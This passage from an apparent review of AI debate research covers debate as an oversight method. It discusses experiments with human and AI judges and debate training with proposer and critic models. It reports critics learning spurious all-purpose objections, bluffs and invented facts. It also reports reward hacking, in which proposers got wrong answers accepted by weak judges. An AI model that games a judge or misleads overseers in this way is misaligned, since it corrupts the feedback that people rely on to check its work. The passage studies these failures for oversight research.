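*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the first version of the protocol online. Barnes replied that she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it solved the examples she and Christiano had given. Jacob Pfau, who has also worked on debate with Irving, asked why, since the protocol stops obfuscated arguments from winning. Barnes answered that anyone can do that by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she and Christiano had posed was to tell obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that are just as long and fragile.

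She is right. The protocol defeats the dishonest argument about RSA-2048, but it would also reject an honest argument about floating ice if one mistake among thirty claims could overturn it. Brown-Cohen and Irving do not dispute this limit. Their summary leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments, and Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment. Rejecting a good argument is also much safer than accepting a bad one, unless it happens so often that the method becomes unusable.

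How often it would happen depends on whether honest debaters can find better arguments. Barnes acknowledges that the debaters in her experiments may have argued badly and could have used more independent lines of evidence. For the ice cube, a debater might offer one calculation using forces, another using weights, and the result of a kitchen experiment. According to Brown-Cohen and Irving, enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. But the judge would have to know that the evidence is independent, because three textbooks that copied the same mistake provide no more evidence than one.

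Bob also has to be roughly Alice's equal. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes both can draw on the same knowledge, as two copies of one model could. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

Pfau suggested a way to test how often stable arguments are available. Two debaters who can see a textbook's proof would argue about whether the proof uses a particular theorem, before a judge who can't see it. The dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so checking the logic would not settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau was not sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

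## Experiments in which judges hear AI debaters

If every argument could be met with an equally convincing empty objection, hearing a second debater would not help a judge. Experiments can measure how far real judges are from this situation by comparing their accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when judging alone or after hearing a single adviser. The researchers in this section did not train their debaters to win.

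### Stories the judge could not read

Most of the early experiments used questions about short stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions. Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judge. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the experimenters, they hired half of New York University's debate team, gave the debaters stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and let them show the judge quotations that were certified as genuine. Judges did significantly better after debate than after consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got the same result with language models as the debaters. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as the consultants did. However, the AI judge in the consultancy experiments accepted the consultant's answer about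 90% of the time, so it had little chance of catching a lie.

The quotations matter because an all-purpose argument can't contain them. Suppose the question is whether a ship's cook knew about a leak. A debater could say "The author hints at it throughout" about any claim and any story, but a quoted line in which the cook stuffs his apron into the crack has to be in the text. Hiding the story also makes debate look good because the debaters tell the judge things the judge can't otherwise learn. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave AI judges tasks without hidden material, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

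### COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played both debaters or the lone consultant, with reference sources to cite. Judges gave an answer, spent three rounds reading and questioning the AI, and answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind. These are the shares of correct answers:

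| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of all debate sessions and 22.9% of all consultancy sessions, or about 13% and 36% of the sessions they began with a right answer. Sceptics showed similar patterns under both methods, and the 4.7-point difference in their final accuracy between the two could be due to chance.

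The consultant argued for a randomly chosen side, but judges still found its cases persuasive. The next table, worked out from the accuracy figures that Rahman and colleagues report, gives the share of sessions in which the judge ended up agreeing with the consultant:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the consultant's | 90% | 81% |
| Opposite to the consultant's | 75% | 51% |
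| All sessions | 84% | 63% |

The bottom row gives a likelihood ratio of 1.34. Someone who started at even odds and learned only that a judge had accepted the consultant's case should be 57% confident in it. They could have been 61% confident by using the judge's first answer and ignoring the AI.

An opponent therefore helped these judges, at least the mainstream ones, to resist a case that GPT-4o would have made for either answer. Judges in consultancy could also ask questions, but only the adviser they were trying to check could answer. The evidence is weaker than the 896 sessions suggest, because they come from 68 people and one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. Rahman and colleagues tested claims about the climate only with AI judges, so the human result is limited to COVID-19.

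### When people expect the AI to be right

Unlike these consultants, real chatbots are usually right, and people know it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects people who are supposed to check the AI. They gave 192 people hard questions of a kind that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time, and told them the model was usually but not always right. Everyone could discuss the question with GPT-4, and half of them first read arguments it had written for both possible answers.

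Reading both arguments made no difference to accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions where the model was wrong. One explanation is that people who see a decent case for each answer realise that a decent case is weak evidence, and trust the model less. That would help when the model is wrong and hurt when it is right. If the model is right three times as often as it is wrong, a 3-point loss on the questions it gets right would cancel a 9-point gain on those it gets wrong. People who could recognise the weaker argument would do better when the model is wrong without doing worse when it is right.

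In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's long answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the incorrect ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, the people who had exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't, a strategy that won't catch a model's mistakes on subjects the person knows nothing about.

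### How much the truth helps an adviser

Accuracy can make this kind of deference look like good oversight. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts everything it writes, the judge is 90% accurate. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, criticise assigned consultancy as a benchmark and propose scoring an oversight method by how much better an adviser does when it argues for the truth than for a falsehood. The score is zero if the judge accepts everything or if the adviser's arguments work equally well for either answer, so it is close to a direct measure of how much all-purpose persuasion a method lets through.

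A simple version subtracts the success rate when arguing for the wrong answer from the success rate when arguing for the right one. In the COVID-19 experiment, the consultant succeeded 84% of the time when right and 63% when wrong, a difference of 21 points. In the debates, the side arguing for the truth won 70% of the time and the other side won 30%, a difference of 40 points.

Some of that difference comes from what judges already knew, so each method's score needs to be compared with the score for judges who hear nothing. If judges in the consultancy condition had ignored the AI and kept their first answers, the consultant would have "succeeded" 61% of the time when right and 39% when wrong, a difference of about 23 points. The actual difference was slightly smaller. Judges in the debate condition started out a little more accurate, so ignoring the AI would have given a difference of 26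 points, and the debate added about 14.

### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues used 100 debates about science and technology questions on which most people have only a vague belief, such as whether anyone has built a supersonic passenger aircraft. Each person read one debate or consulted one adviser, and answered the same question before and after.

Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 21% switching from a wrong answer to a right one and 4% from right to wrong. Among 80 people who consulted a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 20% switching to a right answer and 23% to a wrong one. Their confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than after debate.

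The debate group had started below chance, probably through bad luck, and part of its gain may be a return to normal. There is a way to check this, because another 232 people read the same debates before going on to discuss them with others. Adding them in gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59% on reading the debate. That is a smaller gain than 16 points, and more believable. Of the people who had been right, 16% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 35% of those who had been wrong who switched to the right one. (The final accuracies after debate and consultancy, 57.6% and 48.8%, are close enough that the gap between them could be chance in groups of this size.)

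Combining people's verdicts helped a little more. Carro and colleagues grouped readers of the same debate in threes, and the majority vote was right 62.5% of the time. If three judges were each right 59% of the time and their mistakes were independent, their majority vote would be right 63% of the time. The comparison is rough because there were only 72 groups, but there is no sign that a single argument was fooling everybody at once. Letting people discuss the debate raised their confidence but did not change their accuracy.

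### AI judges on the same debates

The results for AI judges were much more mixed. These are their accuracies before and after reading the debates, to the nearest percentage point:

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |
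| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 59% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are clearly more than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of these facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so true arguments added little, but false ones could still mislead them. In another version, the researchers told the judges what to believe about each topic. Half of these beliefs were false, which brought accuracy down to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61% for GPT-4o, but barely helped the other three large models. This version is hard to interpret because the researchers told judges both to stay in character and to change their minds if given strong reasons.

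The small models had a cruder bias toward whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second, so it chose the first argument 73% of the time even when that argument was false. Any argument can be placed first, whatever its content, and position influenced Gemma more than truth did. Llama had the same bias, with accuracies of 83% and 42%, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear sign of it. Llama would have looked like an excellent judge if the true side had always come first, but Carro and colleagues presented every debate in both orders, which exposed the bias.

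### A critic that is free to agree

In the COVID-19 and science debates, each debater had an assigned side. The opponent objected whether the answer was right or wrong, so only the content of its objections could help the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model, acting as critic, was free to agree or disagree, giving reasons. The two then exchanged further messages, and a weaker model from the same family decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

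They scored judges with macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who calls everything correct scores badly. The table shows how much adding the critic changed that score, in points out of 100. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, show how often the critic objected.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Objections to wrong solutions | Objections to right solutions |
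|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 49% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 73% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 47% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 63% | 16% |

Even the worst of these critics was nearly four times as likely to object to a wrong solution as to a right one, so none of them came close to objecting to everything. In the three pairings where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from endorsing wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, endorsed a wrong solution in 18% of cases without the critic and 8% with it.

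An informative critic did not always help the judge. The Opus and gpt-oss critics had almost the same objection rates, and each was mistaken about one solution in five, yet only the Opus judge benefited. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to how accurate each judge was alone. Shown only the solution, Opus 4.5 was wrong 37% of the time, so it could learn a lot from a critic that was wrong 22% of the time. The gpt-oss judge was wrong 17% of the time, which was already slightly better than its critic. Across the five pairings, debate helped whenever the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and only then. They acknowledge that five pairings is a small number for a rule like this. But when they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that was already serving as critic, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, as the rule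 predicts.

A critic whose criticism doesn't depend on the answer therefore can't help, because it is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding a second proposer to defend a separate solution didn't help either. The judge's score stayed about the same with the larger Qwen models and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller ones.

### What the replies added

In the theory of debate, the exchange that follows an objection is important because it lets an honest debater expose an empty objection. In these experiments the exchange made almost no difference. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message did as well as judges who saw the whole debate. In the three pairings that benefited, judges reached the same verdict under both conditions in 94% to 99% of cases.

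The exception is the pairing of smaller Qwen models, in which the critic wrongly objected to 16% of right solutions, giving the proposer many bad objections to answer. Adding the proposer's replies moved 104 verdicts from rejection to endorsement and 28 the other way. Wrongful rejections fell from 11.4% of cases to 7.5%, but wrongful endorsements rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. The replies persuaded this judge whether or not the solution was right. They rescued about as many wrong solutions as right ones, even though there were nearly twice as many right ones to rescue.

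### Following the critic's reasons or only its verdict

A judge can benefit from a good critic without understanding the objection, just by noticing whether the critic agreed. Elasky and colleagues think their better judges did more than that. They had Claude Opus review samples of the transcripts, and it classified the Qwen3.5-35B judge as having done its own checking in 98% of the debates it judged correctly. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one. After an objection, it tended to summarise the dispute and stop checking. No human verified these classifications.

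The same researchers are less sure in a later online post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of solutions it classified correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some drop is expected, because critics probably make their mistakes on the harder problems. Still, the researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges rubber-stamping a critic who is better than they are. They did not try showing some judges the critic's verdict without its reasons, which would have helped to settle this. If the judges are rubber-stamping, the gains mostly reflect the critic's honesty and provide very little evidence about whether anyone could spot an all-purpose objection.

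The post also adds mathematics problems, bringing the total to eight pairings, five of which show gains. In one of those five, the gpt-oss judge scored 68 after reading the proposer's defence of its solution and 75 after a debate. It also scored 75 when it saw the solution with no arguments, so the critic had only undone the harm that the proposer's advocacy caused.

A commenter objected that a critic who may agree is part of a "scaffolded grader", and that scalable oversight needs tests with adversarial debaters. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version was not adversarial. The objection is fair because a critic that gains nothing from a false objection has little reason to make one, so low rates of empty criticism in this setting don't show what a critic would do if it were rewarded for winning. The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favours debate because consultancy makes judges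 agree too readily. The researchers replied that plain accuracy also rose, by 8 to 11 points in the three pairings that had originally benefited.

### Stock objections in the transcripts

Carro and colleagues did not classify their debaters' arguments. Elasky and colleagues classified what critics and judges did, but had no category for objections that would fit any answer. Their closest category is invented objections to correct solutions, and their examples of these are very specific.

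In one debate, a critic worked through a correct program by hand, skipped a line that updates a counter, and claimed that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same mistake. A parallel argument can't expose an invented fact like this, so someone has to run the program. Invented facts made up between 3% and 11% of all cases in the programming tasks but less than 2% in the puzzles, where the judge could test a claimed rule against several worked examples.

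The useful objections were just as specific and could be checked by the judge. One program was supposed to build a tree, a branching diagram of linked points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a requested total. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out that with *n* points the total can never be less than 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. The judge tried three points and a total of 3, and the program accepted this request and built a tree with a total of 5. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics in general for "falsifiable checks, not generic disagreement".

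A specific objection still helps only if the judge tests it. In another debate, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge responded with a table that wrongly gave the program a special rule for zero, and endorsed the program with 99% confidence.

Carro and colleagues print a sample debate containing an argument that comes close to a stock objection. The debater arguing against the true statement that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The same argument could be used against any claim of a ban, provided the listener can be persuaded that the banned thing never existed. A judge could test it on the Prohibition-era ban on alcohol, but would learn little, because everyone knows that alcohol exists and the premise fails at once. The argument fails in the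 debate because supersonic passenger aircraft did exist, as the opposing debater pointed out by naming Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976.

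## Debate training and critics that object to everything

The critics that Elasky and colleagues studied lost nothing by agreeing with a correct solution. In debate training they would, because training rewards each side for winning. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earned high rewards. The usual game has four steps:

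1. A proposer writes a solution to a problem.
2. A critic attacks the solution. In longer versions the proposer then replies, and the critic may get a final word.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides whether the solution is correct. The judge is usually a weaker model, and training leaves it unchanged.
4. The proposer earns a reward if the judge accepts the solution, and the critic earns one if the judge rejects it.

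One model normally plays both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The proposer can give whichever answer is most likely to win, because nobody assigns it a wrong one to defend. If critics can show the judge real mistakes, the answer most likely to win should usually be the correct one.

### What the rewards teach the critic

Suppose the judge rejects solutions at these rates:

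| | Critic agrees | Critic makes an empty objection | Critic points out a real mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 10% | 30% | (there is none) |
| Wrong solution | 40% | 50% | 80% |

The critic's average reward is the rate at which the judge rejects solutions. It earns three times as much by attacking a correct solution as by agreeing with it, and it is not penalized for being wrong, so it will learn to object every time. Training still rewards it for finding real mistakes, because they persuade the judge more often than empty objections do. But if the critic discovers an empty objection that makes the judge reject 80% of all solutions, right or wrong, looking for real mistakes no longer increases its reward. The proposer then stops learning too, because correct solutions earn no more reward than wrong ones.

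Honesty would benefit the critic only if the judge rejected fewer correct solutions after an empty objection than after the critic agreed.

### Spurious critiques in competition mathematics

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which a critic learned to object to everything. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's verdicts supply the rewards.) Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen3-30B model as proposer and critic on hard competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the longer version of their game, the critic spoke twice and had the last word.

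The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, such as by calling it incomplete and short of a proof. Wells and colleagues call these *spurious critiques*. They would apply to almost any textbook solution, since authors leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. Sometimes the critic agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its last message, when the proposer could no longer answer. Objections from a critic that condemns everything have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the judge should have ignored the mere fact that it objected. But after about 50 rounds of training, the judge began to reject far more correct solutions.

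The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway, ending higher than when Wells and colleagues trained the proposer without a critic but lower than when they used the true answers as the reward. When they used a stronger judge, the same Qwen model that was debating, the critic took longer to start objecting to everything, and all the training methods produced about the same accuracy.

A judge whose accuracy is falling can still provide a useful training signal, because training compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces the ones that did better than the rest. Suppose the harsh critiques lead the judge to reject 75% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions are correct, the judge reaches the right verdict only 38% of the time. But a correct solution still has a 25% chance of acceptance, compared with 10% for a wrong one, so training still pushes the proposer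 toward correct solutions.

The main results of this small experiment come from a single run of each method, and Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training, and think this is why Wells and colleagues had to restrict the length of its reasoning.

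### Google DeepMind's training runs

In an August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used harder problems and stronger models. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The proposer and critic were a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 67% of the problems itself. The proposer's solve rate started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

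These are the peak accuracies on problems that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed roughly 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth, but this figure is uncertain because only one run used the true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the critic raised the peak at 99.9%, though they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

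The results after the peak matter more than the two points. Without a critic, the proposer then learned to get wrong answers accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is called *reward hacking*. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before. On a task with no answer key, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so they would need a method that does not reduce accuracy if they train past that point.

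All of this depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favored, until it won on almost all prompts. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and training was stable with all three.

Under a limit, the critic learned two main strategies. One was to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. The other was to complain about the wording of the problem, for instance that it did not say whether the numbers should be real or complex. This complaint could be made about a great many algebra problems, and it sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority, which is some evidence that this judge could resist a stock objection. Kenton and colleagues found these strategies by reviewing transcripts, partly with automated help, and do not report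 how common each one was.

Telling the critic to be honest did not help. The standard instructions made it an "Honest Broker" whose duty was to confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely did by the end. It behaved the same way as a critic told to make the strongest possible case against every solution.

The judge's ability mattered a great deal. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and restricted its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, which easily fooled the judge. Letting the proposer reply made this weakened judge more reliable, with accuracy close to that of the normal judge without replies. Replies made no difference with the normal judge, which may help explain why they added so little for most of the judges Elasky and colleagues tested.

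The two studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why the judge held up in one and not the other. The word limit, the stronger judge and the harder problems are all plausible explanations. The critic having the last word can't explain the difference by itself, since the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main runs.

### Whether the critic has to learn

A critic that always objects learned to do so in training. Leaving the critic untrained could avoid this, but in DeepMind's early experiments an untrained critic worked no better than no critic. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, got a result that seems to conflict with DeepMind's.

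The researchers imitated training by generating many outputs and selecting the best. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker judge scored the results. The researchers could then calculate how accurate a proposer would be if it always submitted the most convincing of, say, ten solutions, and whether it would be more accurate if the critic also chose the most damaging of ten critiques. This cost about $500 per question, so they used only 28 questions, on programming, visual puzzles and computer-checked proofs.

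Without a critic, choosing the programs that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding one ordinary critique prevented this. Choosing the most damaging critique instead made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks. Replies from the proposer helped with programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs.

The critic was instructed not to concede, so the judge must have been learning something from the content of its objections. A later analysis in the comments on Arcadia's post also suggests this. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking out the harshest critique mostly did not, as one would expect if each critique provides noisy evidence.

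One of their examples shows what the judge was responding to. A program relied on a guessed formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique included several small cases, none of which showed the formula to be wrong, but still called it "almost certainly wrong." The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. According to a stronger critique, the right answer for a star with two arms of one point each was 4, while the formula gives 6. With that critique, the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

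The right answer is 5. The first move reaches one arm and the second returns to the centre. Reaching the other arm then takes 3 more moves on average, because half the time the next move goes the wrong way and wastes two moves. The critique was right that the formula fails in this case, but its own figure was also wrong. If the program had correctly given 5, the same critique would have counted against it, and a judge who did not redo the calculation might have rejected the program just as firmly.

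For another wrong program, even the strongest critique contained no input that broke the program. It contained two examples, a concession that the program handled both, and a claim that a more complicated case could make it fail. A critic could make that claim about almost any program. On this question, choosing harsher critiques reduced accuracy.

*RLAC* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile the findings about untrained critics. Its critic names one likely flaw in a piece of work, such as a false statement in a biography or a test that a program will fail, and an outside checker decides whether the critic is right. With a fixed critic, the share of tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, because the model writing the programs adapted to the critic. When the critic kept training, the share stayed above 39%. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough for a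 single round of selection but become less useful as a proposer trains against it. Arcadia's method could not detect such a decline, because neither side learned between questions.

### Training with assigned answers

An earlier experiment avoided the one-sided critic by giving each debater an answer to defend. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama model to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had adjusted with human verdicts, partly to stop it from agreeing too readily. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the initial ones. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge did not produce a similar gain.

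Both sides in a debate can use the same stock objection. In a sample debate about why a family is travelling through space, each debater says the other's case "is based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. Arnesen and colleagues point out that rewarding a strategy that persuades regardless of the truth, such as repetition, should not make the judge more accurate.

The benefit probably came from the quotations. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as the initial ones, while the consultant seemed to quote less. Refutation apparently did little, because the judge was almost as accurate after reading speeches by two consultants who never saw each other's arguments (75%) as after reading a debate (77%). The study therefore shows that training debaters can bring out more evidence, but it gives little reason to think that they learned to expose each other's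 bad arguments.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small Llama models for prover-estimator debate on questions about long stories. In this kind of debate, the opponent gives a probability for each of the prover's subclaims. At the end of each debate, a stronger model decided whether the last subclaim was true.

The estimator and prover learned very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, the prover hardly changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level. Anyone can give an estimate of 50% for a claim they know nothing about, so an estimator that always does this is no more informative than a critic that always objects.

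Guan and Hou think the failure reveals a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn from them, and is not just a matter of scale, but their experiment can't establish that. The largest model had 8 billion parameters and trained for only 120 rounds, and the debates were short. They also had the estimator learn directly from the stronger model's verdicts, whereas in the theory's protocol it loses whatever the prover wins from its bad estimates. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say the results do not refute the theory.

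### Whether bad critiques matter

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an online post about the DeepMind experiments, defend a version of the view that nobody needs to worry about what the critic says if the proposer improves. They call the critic Bob and "mostly do not care about what precisely Bob is doing", because after training, developers keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to an attorney who argues a case as strongly as possible, whatever the truth. He may even lie, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers.

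This is reasonable as long as correct solutions survive the attacks more often than wrong ones. They evidently did in both mathematics experiments, since the proposers improved. A tough critic may even help, because the proposer has to write solutions that leave little room for doubt.

The other view is that a judge who can't tell real criticism from bluster will fail when the tasks get harder. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also take this worry seriously. They had hoped the critic would argue like an attorney, but it also made silly attempts to impress the judge with capital letters and talk of catastrophic errors. They had to restrict the critic to keep training stable, and the restriction may leave it unable to explain a subtle flaw.

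Mathematics is also a favourable case because the judge can redo much of the work. A judge who could not would depend more on the debaters, like the weakened judge, which fell for bluffs. In a more worrying experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and used the true answers to reward the critic whenever the judge reached the right verdict. The critic no longer had any reason to attack a correct solution, but it improved only slowly. When they rewarded the critic for its own verdicts instead, it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. So the model could recognise the truth but had trouble convincing this judge of it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn, or its verdicts too erratic for the critic to learn from.

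Critique quality would also matter if anyone used the critic after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose sometimes running the whole debate on a finished model's work to catch misbehaviour. A critic that objects to everything would be no help there, because it would object whether or not the model had misbehaved.

The first view therefore fits the results so far, but the judge was fairly competent on the problems tested. The second view is a prediction about other problems. The experiments with a weakened judge and with a truthful critic support it, although both were about mathematics.

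### Proposed remedies

The word limit is the only remedy aimed at the critic that has clearly worked in debate training. It addresses only the judge's tendency to favor longer arguments. A critic can still write "this falls short of a complete proof" in seven words, so a limit won't stop short, empty objections that persuade the judge. In DeepMind's early experiments, allowing the judge to declare a draw worked no better than training without a critic.

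Wells and colleagues suggest a heavy penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. None of these studies included one. But someone has to decide whether the proposer has shown this. If the same judge decides, the proposer has a reason to call every critique spurious, since that accusation is as easy to make about a good critique as a bad one.

Two methods outside debate avoid this problem by having something other than the original judge check the objection. In *RLAC*, the critic earns a reward only when the checker confirms the specific fault it has named. An objection like "This biography is unreliable" would earn nothing because it names no specific fault. The method raised the share of correct facts in short biographies from 65% to 89%. A method that checked every fact reached 87% but needed nearly six times as many checks. But RLAC's result depends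 entirely on the checker. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the biographies were slightly less accurate than before training.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with a model that graded mathematical proofs. The model was rewarded for giving the same score as human experts, so it could get the full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues used expert ratings to train a second model to check whether the flaws existed and justified the score. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the first model's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The second model supplied both the reward and the quality ratings, so part of the increase may come from the first model learning what the second rates highly, rather than from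 better analyses. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding one, which is encouraging for a penalty on spurious critiques. But their checker learned from mathematicians' ratings, and nobody has an equivalent for questions that experts can't settle.

Wells and colleagues also suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time. The debaters in the 2024 experiment by Arnesen and colleagues did this in both rounds, but the experiment had no version with alternating turns for comparison, and nobody has tested the idea with a proposer and a critic. Writing simultaneously would stop a critic from saving its attack for a moment when the proposer can't reply. It would do much less against all-purpose critiques, because a critic can write one without knowing what the proposer will say.

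Using several judges might help if they have different weaknesses, though it would not protect against an objection that convinces all of them. Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a varied panel might reduce that risk. Arnesen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how far judges share such errors. They showed their models' arguments to a second judge, GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. The debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with the second (a correlation of 0.98), but for the consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with, and a second judge would have exposed some of them.

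Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before using debate, developers check that the critic is more accurate than the judge on a small set of problems with known answers. DeepMind's critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, so developers would have to repeat the check as training went on.
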